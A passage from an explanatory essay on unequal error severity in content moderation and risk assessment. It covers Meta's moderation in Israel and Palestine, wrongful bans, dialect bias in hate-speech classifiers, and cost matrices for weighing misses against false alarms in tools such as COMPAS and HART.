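The best-documented case of unequal moderation concerns the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Hamas governed Gaza, and the United States lists it as a terrorist organisation. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing. The Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. BSR published the review, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, in September 2022.

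BSR found false alarms and misses in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier (software that sorts posts by type) for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting.

A false alarm silences the person who posted, while a miss leaves the people the post attacks exposed. Arabic speakers had more of the false alarms, and Palestinians were presumably the targets of some of the hostile Hebrew posts that Meta missed. But Meta also missed incitement against Israelis, praise of Hamas and antisemitic posts in several languages.

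Meta's penalties widened the gap. Meta punished violations of its policy on dangerous organisations, which covers praise of listed terrorist groups, with longer or additional restrictions. According to BSR, Meta treated incitement to violence and hate speech as less severe, and punished them with measures such as making an account harder to find. Meta could therefore penalise someone it wrongly accused of praising Hamas more heavily than someone it wrongly accused of inciting violence.

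Palestinians were also more likely to be accused, rightly or wrongly, of praising a listed group, because Hamas ran Gaza's government, some political candidates belonged to listed groups, and Meta's policy made no exception for praising what such a group did in government. This part of the gap came from the rules and penalties as well as the software, so equal error rates for Arabic and Hebrew would not have closed it.

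BSR identified false strikes as a key problem. Users whose posts Meta had wrongly removed became less visible on the platform, and their strikes stayed unless they appealed. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find, but not when it placed their posts lower in other people's feeds. Users could be penalized for Meta's mistake without knowing it, at a time when activists and journalists most needed an audience.

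One human error affected far more people than a single wrong flag would. An employee at an outside contractor was copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid search results for a hashtag that people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Dialect may have added to the false alarms. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because that dialect is less common and the software learned from human moderators who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent posts to moderators who didn't speak the right dialect. BSR suggested investigating these possible causes but did not measure their effects.

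BSR found no intentional bias, either at Meta as a whole or among individual employees. It did find unintentional bias, meaning that policies that looked neutral or were required by law affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a journalist loses the same audience whether or not the bias was intended.

The review is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. BSR used internal data from Meta and judged it too weak to publish in detail. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but had no figures on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Meta also had no measure of how many rule-breaking posts it missed, so the finding about Hebrew rests on internal documents and interviews.

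Meta (2022) committed to implementing ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of another four. It rejected one, a proposal to fund research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms, and was still assessing six. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier and tightened control of the list of blocked words. It had not yet committed to making strikes proportional to the violation, the recommendation that dealt most directly with severity.

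In October 2023, after a new war began, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. The newspaper also reported that Meta had lowered the certainty its software needed to hide a hostile comment, from the usual 80% to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. The lower threshold probably caused more false alarms, although hiding a comment is a milder penalty than a strike.

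By September 2024, Meta (2024) counted ten recommendations as complete and five as still in progress. It had begun removing unclear references to the most dangerous events or ideologies without giving a strike, and it allowed more discussion of listed groups in contexts such as elections and peace agreements. These changes reduce the harm of a mistake even if the software makes as many mistakes as before. Meta had not finished building a system to send Arabic posts to moderators who know the dialect.

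### Bans for alleged child exploitation

In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users began to report that Meta had wrongly banned them for child exploitation. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about wrongful bans of various kinds, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, a 21-year-old woman in Texas, wondered whether the software had misjudged her age in a picture of her and a friend in bikini tops. Meta never told her which post had caused the ban. It restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office.

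Another user, a former teacher in London, appealed for a month. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and upheld the ban. Meta later restored the account and apologised, but banned him from Instagram again hours after the BBC asked about him. He feared the police would come to his door. In Canada, the owner of a spray-tanning business told CTV News she had lost half her clients after a ban under the same policy, although no children had ever appeared on her accounts.

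The complaints continued into 2026. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about an account ban, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on reporting by the New York Times, describes how hackers seized the accounts of a Juneteenth group's organiser, who then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. The software may have correctly identified the material but wrongly attributed it to her.

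These reports show that wrongful bans happened and that some lasted for months. They don't show how common wrongful bans were, because reporters hear from people who complain and usually can't see the evidence Meta saw. Meta removes many accounts that do exploit children, and some guilty users will also say they are innocent. The reversals are stronger evidence than the complaints, because Meta could have defended those bans but withdrew them.

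Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. In July 2026, a spokesman said Meta's new AI moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times had raised. Neither percentage shows whether the new tools make fewer false accusations of the most serious kind.

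Users and Meta also disagree about who decides appeals. Many users who wrote to the Board believed that no human had looked at their cases, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Both could be true if software rejects many appeals before they reach a person. The London teacher's case suggests that a human check isn't always enough.

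People accused of the most serious violations may also have the fewest ways to appeal. EU law lets users take disputes with platforms to independent bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects the centre can't consider. Even for other bans, platforms rarely handed over the material needed to review them, according to Courthouse News. When the centre did see a removed post, it overturned the platform's decision 52% of the time. People are more likely to dispute a decision when they have a good case, so this figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall.

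No published data show whether these bans hit some groups harder than others. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports critics' complaint that Meta's account bans often affect queer and progressive users. This allegation covers bans in general, and testing it would require the number of wrongful bans in each group and the number of users at risk. Meta may not have those numbers either. In 2024 it had tested one way to compare how its products treated people of different races and was still looking for others.

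### What Meta's accuracy figures count

Meta reported large improvements in the same months that users were complaining about these bans. In December 2024, it was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company then cut its mistakes in the United States in half by the end of March. It switched off some error-prone systems and required more certainty before removing a post. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction had passed 75%.

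Later reports give precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. The precision figures and this one can both be true because they use different totals, as in the argument over COMPAS. Roughly one removal in ten is wrong, but most posts are never removed.

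All of these figures count a wrong spam label and a wrong accusation of child exploitation as one mistake each. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 mistakes a week, of which 900 are mild and 100 are grave accusations. If it improves only its software for mild violations and cuts those mistakes to 400, the total falls by half. But there are still 100 false accusations of something grave, and their share of all mistakes rises from 10% to 20%.

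That example resembles what Meta did. From January 2025, it relied more on user reports to find less severe violations but kept searching for the most serious ones itself. Its mistakes may therefore have become fewer but more severe on average. No published figure confirms this. Still, the fact that Meta halved its mistakes is not evidence against the people who say it falsely accused them.

Removing fewer posts can also reduce mistakes without making any single decision more reliable. Meta acted on less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025. This could have let more violations through, but Meta reported that the amount of violating content people saw was largely unchanged, apart from small increases in bullying and in violent and graphic content.

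Precision would barely change if the worst mistakes became much more common. If a platform removes a million posts and 90,000 of the removals are wrong, its precision is 91%. If 1,000 of those mistakes are false accusations of child exploitation and that number doubles, precision falls to 90.9%. Meta estimates precision from samples and gives a range, so a change that small could easily fall within that range.

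The definition also leaves out mistakes about which rule a post broke. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff label each sampled item as violating or not violating. A crude joke that broke a rule on bullying but was removed as a terrorist threat might therefore count as a correct removal. Meta also counts pieces of content, so a mistake that leads to someone losing an account need not count for more than one that removes a single comment.

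Some published data separate mistakes by the violation alleged. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has a page for each policy area, with sections on appeals and restored content. But restored posts are a poor measure of error, because they include only the mistakes that someone noticed, and Meta sometimes restores a post because circumstances have changed. Meta also doesn't always allow appeals when there are extreme safety concerns.

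Reports required by EU law are the most likely places to find error rates for particular accusations. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to estimate the error rates of their automated moderation. A separate regulation requires companies to report false positives when they scan private messages for child abuse material. But Meta's (2025) report under that regulation covers only unencrypted messages on Messenger and Instagram, so it can't give an error rate for all the bans users have complained about.

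The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable, with bans under "one and done" rules counted separately. That would show how many people receive the heaviest penalty after a single decision. To find a severity gap, an evaluator would also need to know what share of those bans were mistakes in each group of users.

### Facebook's attempt to rank hateful posts

In 2019 and 2020, a team of Facebook researchers tried to make the company's moderation software account for the severity of hate speech, in a project called "Worst of the Worst", or WoW. The Washington Post described the project in two articles based on internal documents. It dealt mainly with hate speech that the software missed. Facebook's rules protected every race and sex equally, and its software was good at catching simple insults such as "men are pigs". According to one internal document, about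 90% of the hate speech Facebook took down expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, although the period this covered is unclear.

The researchers showed users 75 hateful posts and asked how harmful they were. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The team also scored different kinds of attack by their likely harm, so that the software would rank "gay people are disgusting" ahead of "men are pigs".

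Facebook adopted only part of the plan. In 2020 it stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them. The researchers had wanted to limit automatic deletion to the worst attacks on Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people. The Post reported that senior executives rejected this because they feared it would protect some groups over others, and that staff had warned of a backlash from conservatives.

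The executives had a reasonable objection, since a user attacked for being white or male can fairly ask why the same words should be treated as less serious, and a rule that names five groups will leave out others who face violence. Defenders of the project could reply that the same words don't do the same harm, because an insult that recalls a history of violence and exclusion can frighten people in a way that "men are pigs" usually doesn't. The users in the survey seemed to agree. Software that treats all insults alike also has unequal effects if it mostly deletes the ones that are easy to detect.

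The survey supports a position between the two. Users rated a violent comment about white people among the ten worst, so they were judging what a post said as well as whom it attacked. A score that combined both would answer part of the objection, because a threat against anyone would outrank a mild insult. The score would still depend on whose ratings were used, a problem that arises whenever someone decides how much worse one mistake is than another.

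Outsiders can't easily check whether Meta still misses worse attacks on some groups than on others. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta recorded how severe a hateful post was but not which group it attacked, so Meta's records could not show whether antisemitism had increased during the fighting. Two years later, Meta was still assessing whether it could track the group attacked.

### Dialect and language

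Software can also mistake the way people write for hostility. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues trained models on collections of tweets that people had labelled, then compared the results for tweets in African American English and tweets in a style more typical of white Americans. On one widely used collection, the model was 94% accurate for African American English and 88% accurate for the other style.

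Yet the model misclassified as offensive about 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in the other style. Its overall accuracy was high because the people who labelled the collection had marked most of the African American English tweets as offensive, and the model's labels usually matched theirs.

The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, or that its author was probably Black, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. Some of the tweets labeled "offensive" in the original collection were therefore probably harmless, which would make the true number of false alarms even higher. Most of the measured false alarms were labeled "offensive" rather than the more severe "hate speech", so their harm would depend on the penalty a platform attached to each label.

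These were small models by today's standards. Large language models use far more context, but changing the dialect can still change their answers. Fahim Faisal and colleagues tested three of them in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), using texts in 60 varieties from ten language groups. The models' ratings of the same content were not fully consistent across dialects, and they agreed even less with human ratings.

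Commercial moderation services have related faults. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), David Hartmann and colleagues audited five of them, including services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, as well as replies to hate speech, and they missed hateful posts that used coded language. People in a targeted group could therefore have their own posts removed while posts attacking them stayed up.

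Meta says its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It also says they understand slang, code words and niche subcultures better. These changes could help close gaps like the one BSR found in Hebrew, for which Meta had no classifier. But software can cover a language and still misread one of its dialects, as may have happened with Palestinian Arabic. A useful test would give a system the same harmless post in several dialects and record which rule, if any, it flagged each version under and what penalty would follow.

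## Choosing how much worse one mistake is than another

A cost matrix is a table that gives the harm of each decision for each true state of affairs. For the college that phones students who are likely to fail, it might look like this, with the nuisance of one phone call counted as 1:

| | Student fails | Student passes |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the student | 1 | 1 |
| Software does not flag the student | 10 | 0 |

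Even a correct flag carries a penalty, because the adviser still has to make the call. To compare systems, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much worse each wrong decision is than the right one for the same student. Missing a failing student has a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for flagging that student, so a miss is worse by 9. Phoning a passing student has a penalty of 1, compared with 0 for not phoning, so a false alarm is worse by 1. The weight, *w*, is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, so here *w* is 9.

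An evaluator who reports a plain error rate has chosen a weight of 1, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 cases, 20 of which have the condition. One classifier never flags anyone, so it misses all 20 and is 80% accurate. Another misses only 5 but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If a miss counts as much as 9 false alarms, the first classifier's mistakes total 180 and the second's total 75. The totals are equal at a weight of 2, so anyone who prefers the first classifier is assuming that a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm.

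Fairness measures contain similar assumptions. A popular one, equality of opportunity, requires equal false negative rates across groups and ignores false positives. According to *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (Günlük and Lawless, 2021), it suits decisions where false negatives harm society much more than false positives. The paper's examples include hiring, where a false negative is a qualified candidate whom the employer turns away.

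### Ten to one, in both directions

The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 18th century that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this is read as a statement about harm, a wrongful acquittal is one tenth as bad as a wrongful conviction and gets a weight of 0.1. But *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* points out that nobody insists on exactly ten. The principle establishes which mistake is worse, but not by how much.

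Probation officials in Philadelphia chose the same number in the opposite direction. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, built a model to predict who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The officials thought a miss would be very serious. False alarms worried them less, because a wrongly flagged person would get closer supervision and more services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, the officials said a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

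For Blackstone, a false alarm meant punishing an innocent person, while in Philadelphia it meant giving someone extra supervision. How much worse one mistake is than another therefore depends on the decision being made, and a court that used the Philadelphia model to decide whom to jail would need to choose a new weight.

Berk and colleagues adjusted the model until it made roughly ten false alarms for every miss. But the ratio of false alarms to misses doesn't measure how much worse one is than the other. The college's 50% threshold, for example, treats both mistakes as equally bad, yet it produces four misses for every false alarm among day students and equal numbers of each among evening students.

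When the researchers tested the Philadelphia model on new cases, it correctly flagged 147 people, missed 198 and raised 2,193 false alarms. If each miss counts as 10 false alarms, the officials' own figure, those mistakes add up to 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people, for a total of 3,450, so by that measure the department would have done better without the model. The model does better than flagging nobody only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and the break-even weight is higher still if closer supervision prevents only some of the murders. The officials may well have accepted a weight of 15, since they saw so little harm in a false alarm. Their figure of 10 was never precise, and ratios from 7 to 12 gave results that raised no misgivings.

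*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes what happened when the department began to use forecasts for every new case. Its leaders again proposed treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, where a miss now meant failing to flag someone who would commit any serious crime, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. The resulting model flagged far more people than the department could supervise closely. The leaders decided they could handle about 15% of cases as high risk, and the latest model made 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses. Barnes and Hyatt divide the false alarms by the misses and conclude that the leaders considered a miss about 2.6 times as bad. But this is again a ratio of counts, and it depended heavily on staffing, so it doesn't show that anyone had come to think serious crime less harmful.

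The episode also illustrates the objection in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* that weighing errors one at a time ignores how a rule changes the whole system. If a department flags more people than its officers can watch, each correct flag prevents less crime.

In England, Durham Constabulary and researchers at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rates people in police custody as low, moderate or high risk. A "very cautious" error is a high rating for someone who then commits no offence, while a "very dangerous" error is a low rating for someone who then commits a serious one. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, calls the second kind the worst, and the developers say the tool is 98% accurate at avoiding it.

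Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, summarise a validation study that compared HART's ratings with later arrests. In 14,882 custody cases, the tool made 332 very cautious errors and 108 very dangerous ones. About 98% of the people it rated low avoided serious offences. But it gave a moderate rating to more than 700 people who went on to commit one, so it missed nearly half of all serious offenders. These mistakes mattered too, because a moderate rating could make someone eligible for a programme that avoids prosecution. Counting serious offenders rated either low or moderate as misses, HART made 2.8 false alarms per miss on the data used to build it and 2.2 on the later cases. The ratio changed even though the tool had not, which is another reason not to read a ratio of counts as a judgement about harm.

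### Measuring the harm, or asking people about it

An evaluator can track what happens to people after a mistake instead of asking officials. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup* describes a study of people facing minor charges in Harris County, Texas. Those held for at least a week were charged with 11% more new minor offences within a month of their bail hearings than those released. If detention caused the increase, jailing someone needlessly produces some of the crime the court is trying to prevent. The roundup also cites a rise in the risk of a new arrest from 24% after one day in jail to nearly 60% by the twelfth day. This is weaker evidence because courts may hold riskier people for longer.

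*Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* notes that detention can prevent crime while it lasts and, according to some studies, increase it afterwards. A fair estimate of the harm has to include both effects.

Outcome data can show how many robberies or lost jobs follow from each kind of mistake, but not how many lost jobs are as bad as one robbery. Analysts often convert both into money. But a rich person can pay more than a poor person to avoid the same harm, as an article in Inquest explains. Weights based on what people would pay could therefore make mistakes look worse when they happen to a richer group.

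In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson compare harms without converting them to money, by asking people questions such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. If a false alarm means a needless month in jail and a miss means an aggravated assault, the weight is about 1. The answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

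A hospital could ask its patients the same kind of question, such as how many people with harmless chest pain should wait an extra hour so that one person with a heart attack is seen at once. Patients might answer more fairly if they imagined not knowing which of these people they would be, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance.

Surveys about criminal trials give different answers about which mistake is worse. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes a survey of more than 500 US adults, most of whom thought wrongful convictions were worse than wrongful acquittals. But Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 people and found that a majority considered the two equally bad, while a sizeable minority thought wrongful acquittals were worse. According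 to *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types*, people's gender, race and concern about crime shape their preferences, so an average weight depends on who answers. An evaluator who uses a survey should check whether the groups being compared would choose different weights.

People don't always act on the weights they state. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that attitudes to error affected whether people would identify a suspect, but had little to do with whether they would call the police.

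A threshold already in use also implies a weight. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Of ten people at exactly that risk, one has the condition and nine don't, so the clinic is acting as if one miss were as bad as nine false alarms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that this link between thresholds and costs depends on calibration. If people with a 10% score really have a 3% risk, the clinic is unknowingly accepting about 32 false alarms to avoid each miss.

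Stevenson and Mayson's figures suggest that an implied weight can be very different from a considered one. In one study of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court that jailed all of them for that month would hold 39 people needlessly for each one it stopped. That would treat a violent offence as at least 39 times as bad as a month in jail, whereas the survey's median respondent considered an aggravated assault about as bad as a month in jail. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts discount the harm to people in jail. An implied weight is useful for challenging an institution about its practice, but it may reflect habit more than judgement.

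| Source | Who set the figure | Weight of a miss, or false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | A jurist | 0.1 |
| Stevenson and Mayson | Median survey respondent | About 1 (an assault against a month in jail) |
| HART | Developers with Durham police | 2.2 to 2.8 false alarms per miss |
| Barnes and Hyatt | Probation leaders, limited by staffing | 2.6 false alarms per miss |
| Berk and colleagues | Probation officials | 10 |

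### COMPAS at different weights

The choice of weight decides which group fares worse in ProPublica's COMPAS counts. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *w*, a group's average cost per person is its share of false alarms plus *w* times its share of misses:

white defendants: 0.142 + 0.188*w*

Black defendants: 0.218 + 0.144*w*

| Weight of a miss | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
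| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1.7 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 1.66 |

Errors about Black defendants do more harm per person when the weight is below about 1.7, and errors about white defendants do more when it is above that.

The choice of that weight reflects a view about whose harm counts. Someone concerned only with defendants should give a miss a weight of zero, or even a negative one because it favours the defendant, and by that measure Black defendants clearly fare worse. A weight of 10 makes sense only if harm to victims counts heavily, and then the greater harm from mistakes about white defendants falls mostly on other people. Those people may often be white too, since Berk and colleagues note that killings across racial lines are relatively rare in the United States. A high weight could therefore support a claim that COMPAS protects white communities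 less well, but not that it treats white defendants worse.

The reversal point also depends on the data. Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many people with new arrests, which inflated the number of misses. If those extra people made up the same share of new arrests in both groups, removing them would move the reversal point from about 1.7 to about 3.3. A weight of 2.6 lies between the two, so the ranking at that weight isn't dependable.

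### Reporting a range of weights

When people can't agree on a weight, an evaluator can report the results for a range of weights and mark where the ranking changes. The range should come from figures people have defended for that kind of decision. For a decision to jail someone, Blackstone's 0.1 and the survey's 1 are both below the COMPAS reversal point, so the errors about Black defendants are worse under either. For a decision about closer supervision, the Philadelphia officials' 10 is well above that point, so the ranking reverses. The disagreement is then about how the court uses the score, which is easier to settle than the exact weight.

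Lombardo et al. and Flores et al. suggest averaging a system's performance over a range of plausible conditions. This helps a hospital that has to pick one of several models, but an average can hide changes in which group fares worse. Averaged over weights from 0.7 to 2.7, COMPAS's weighted error is almost the same for Black and white defendants, even though each group fares worse over about half of that range.

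Sometimes an evaluator can compare groups without choosing an exact weight for each mistake. In the Californian study of nurses' triage, Black patients were both undertriaged and overtriaged more often than white patients, so they fared worse at any weight if both mistakes do harm. But overtriage can help a patient, and if its benefit were more than about a tenth of the harm of undertriage, Black patients would fare better than white patients in this calculation. An evaluator should therefore check that both mistakes harm the people being compared before claiming that one group is worse off at every weight.

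### Harms that may not fit on one scale

Some people reject the idea of weighing these mistakes against each other. If asked how many people a state may lock up to prevent one crime, they would answer "None!", and Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people hold this view. On this view, no number of prevented burglaries can justify jailing a person for a crime he was never going to commit. Robbery and lost liberty may also be too different to compare numerically.

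One alternative is to put the most severe errors first and consider milder ones only to break ties. Decisions made this way would be extreme. Philadelphia would have to flag all 33,190 people in the test data if avoiding a missed murder always came first, since only that would be sure to miss nobody, and it would flag no one if avoiding a wrongful flag came first.

Ranking works better for comparing groups. If a system makes 50 severe mistakes about one group of 10,000 people and 200 about another, few would object to calling the second group worse off, whatever the number of mild mistakes. But if the counts were 50 and 51, a single severe mistake, which could easily be due to chance, would make the second group count as worse off even if the first had thousands more mild mistakes.

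The other alternative is to cap severe errors and then reduce the rest as far as possible. Suppose the college decides that its software may miss no more than 100 of the day students who will fail. With only two scores, the college would have to flag everyone to meet the cap, making four needless calls for each extra failing student it finds. By accepting the cap, the college treats a miss as at least four times as bad as a needless call, though it never states that weight.

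A cap on severe errors doesn't require people to agree on how much worse one mistake is than another. They only have to agree, for example, that a clinic should send home no more than one in every 1,000 patients having a heart attack. If the cap applies to each group separately, it also prevents a hospital from using fewer mild errors in one group to excuse severe errors in another. But a cap doesn't distinguish between rates below the limit. With a cap of 1%, groups with severe-error rates of 0.1% and 0.9% would both pass, although members of the second face nine times the risk. Evaluators who use a cap should also report the actual rates.

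The objection is most convincing when the question is whether an institution may do something at all. No cost matrix can establish that a court has the right to jail people for crimes they haven't committed. But a court that already does so is accepting one harm to prevent another, and a cost matrix can show whether that makes sense by the court's own standards. Stevenson and Mayson use their survey this way. They take the law's cost-benefit test as given and conclude that most detention to prevent crime fails it.

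### When one person can recover and another can't

Using a single weight means treating every miss as equally harmful, and every false alarm as equally harmful. Lombardo and colleagues let the cost vary from case to case. For example, a phone company predicting which customers will leave can account for some customers being worth more than others. The weight could also be higher for people who are less able to recover from a mistake. An hourly worker may lose a job after three days in jail, while a salaried worker may lose some sleep. A patient sent home by mistake is in more danger if she lives alone and two hours from the hospital.

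There are two reasons to give more weight to mistakes in the more severe categories. The first is that they do more harm, which evaluators can check by following people afterwards. The second is that the same harm matters more when it falls on someone who already has less, which is a moral view that evidence can't settle. An evaluator who accepts both reasons should apply them separately. Otherwise a lost job might be counted twice, as a larger harm and as a sign of disadvantage, and nobody could tell how much of the final gap comes from each reason.

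Stevenson and Mayson's finding that people of different classes gave similar answers doesn't rule out the first reason. Their survey compared jail with crime, and a poor person may suffer more than a rich one from both. The ratio between the two harms would then be the same for both people, even though every mistake harmed the poorer one more.

The strongest objection to such weights is that they could lead to unequal treatment. Facebook's executives rejected harm scores partly because they feared protecting some groups more than others, and a court that used a different threshold for each race would raise a similar concern. Using the weights only to audit a system avoids most of this problem, since nobody gets a different decision because of them. It also helps to base them on a person's circumstances, such as distance from a hospital, instead of assuming that everyone in a group is equally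 vulnerable. The evaluator can publish the comparison with and without the weights, so readers who reject them can still use the results.

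## Comparing groups on severity-weighted error

With a cost matrix, an evaluator can reduce each group's mistakes to one number and compare the groups. The severity-weighted loss is the average cost per person. To calculate it, the evaluator takes every pair of true state and decision, multiplies the share of the group's cases with that pair by the pair's cost, and adds up the results:

loss = Σ (share of the group's cases with this true state and decision) × (cost of this decision for this true state)

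A yes-or-no system has four such pairs, and a five-level triage scale has 25. If right decisions cost nothing, only mistakes contribute to the sum, so the total cost is the number of mistakes times their average cost. Dividing by the number of people gives:

loss = error rate × mean severity per error

Take the two groups of 10,000 people with 500 mistakes each, and let a mild mistake cost 1 and a severe one 10.

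| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild mistakes | 450 | 300 |
| Severe mistakes | 50 | 200 |
| Total cost | 950 | 2,300 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Mean severity per error | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Loss | 0.095 | 0.23 |

The gap in loss is 0.135. An evaluator can split it into a part due to frequency and a part due to severity:

gap = (difference in error rates × average of the two mean severities) + (difference in mean severities × average of the two error rates)

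Here the error rates are equal, so the frequency part is zero. The whole gap comes from the severity part, which is 2.7 × 0.05 = 0.135. Because the error rates are equal, group B would have the higher loss even if the weight of 10 changed, as long as severe mistakes were weighted more than mild ones.

A right decision can have a cost too, as the college's useful phone calls do. The short formula still works if the evaluator counts only the extra cost of each wrong decision, which a perfect system would have avoided. At the college, that extra cost is 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Day students then have a loss of 1.48 and evening students 1.00, although the software's error rate is 20% for both groups.

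A single number also combines how often a system makes mistakes with how severe they are, so a loss of 0.1 in a group of 10,000 could come from 1,000 mild mistakes or 100 severe ones. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which proposes ways to spot harmful AI products before anyone builds them, separates the two by plotting a system's expected performance against the severity of its errors. Errors that are common but mild, or severe but rare, might be acceptable, while errors that are both common and severe carry high risks.

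### How extra mistakes can make a group look better off

Suppose the system now makes 600 more mild mistakes about group B, for a total of 900 mild and 200 severe. Group B's mean severity per error falls from 4.6 to about 2.6 because the added mistakes are all mild, but its loss rises from 0.23 to 0.29. An evaluator who compared only mean severity would report progress, even though 600 people in the group are worse off and nobody is better off.

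If group B had 1,800 mild mistakes, its mean severity would be 1.9, the same as group A's, even though its members would face four times the risk of each kind of mistake. Mean severity can also rise when a developer fixes mistakes. Fixing half of group B's original 300 mild mistakes would raise its mean severity from 4.6 to 6.1.

The split into frequency and severity has the same weakness. After the 600 extra mistakes, the gap of 0.195 divides into 0.136 for frequency and 0.059 for severity. The severity part has more than halved, even though all 200 severe mistakes remain. Splitting the gap by severity class is safer. Severe mistakes contribute 0.15 to the gap before and after the change, while the contribution of mild mistakes rises from −0.015 to 0.045.

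### What other measures leave out

This kind of dilution doesn't affect the severe-error rate, and people can understand the rate without a cost matrix. But it leaves out every mistake below the most severe class. It also depends on which mistakes the evaluator puts in that class, as with CLIP's labels.

Some researchers compare the mix of mistakes instead. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines treatment equality as having the same ratio of misses to false alarms in every group. COMPAS fails this test, with 1.3 misses per false alarm for white defendants and 0.7 for Black defendants in ProPublica's counts.

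But the ratio changes with the base rate. Berk and colleagues imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom are arrested again, and a system that makes 200 misses and 200 false alarms. For a second group, of men, they double the number who are arrested again and change nothing else, and the system makes 400 misses and 200 false alarms. The false positive and false negative rates are 40% for both sexes, but the ratio of misses to false alarms is 1:1 for women and 2:1 for men. Adjusting the system can bring the men's ratio to 1:1, but then it misses 20% of the men who are arrested again, compared with 40% of the women who are.

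The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of mistakes, since ten of each kind give the same ratio as a thousand of each. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects that the definition of treatment equality doesn't name a principle of fairness that it serves. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) offers a rule that is easier to defend, that the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm should be the same for every group.

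For ordered levels, as in triage, the usual statistic is weighted kappa:

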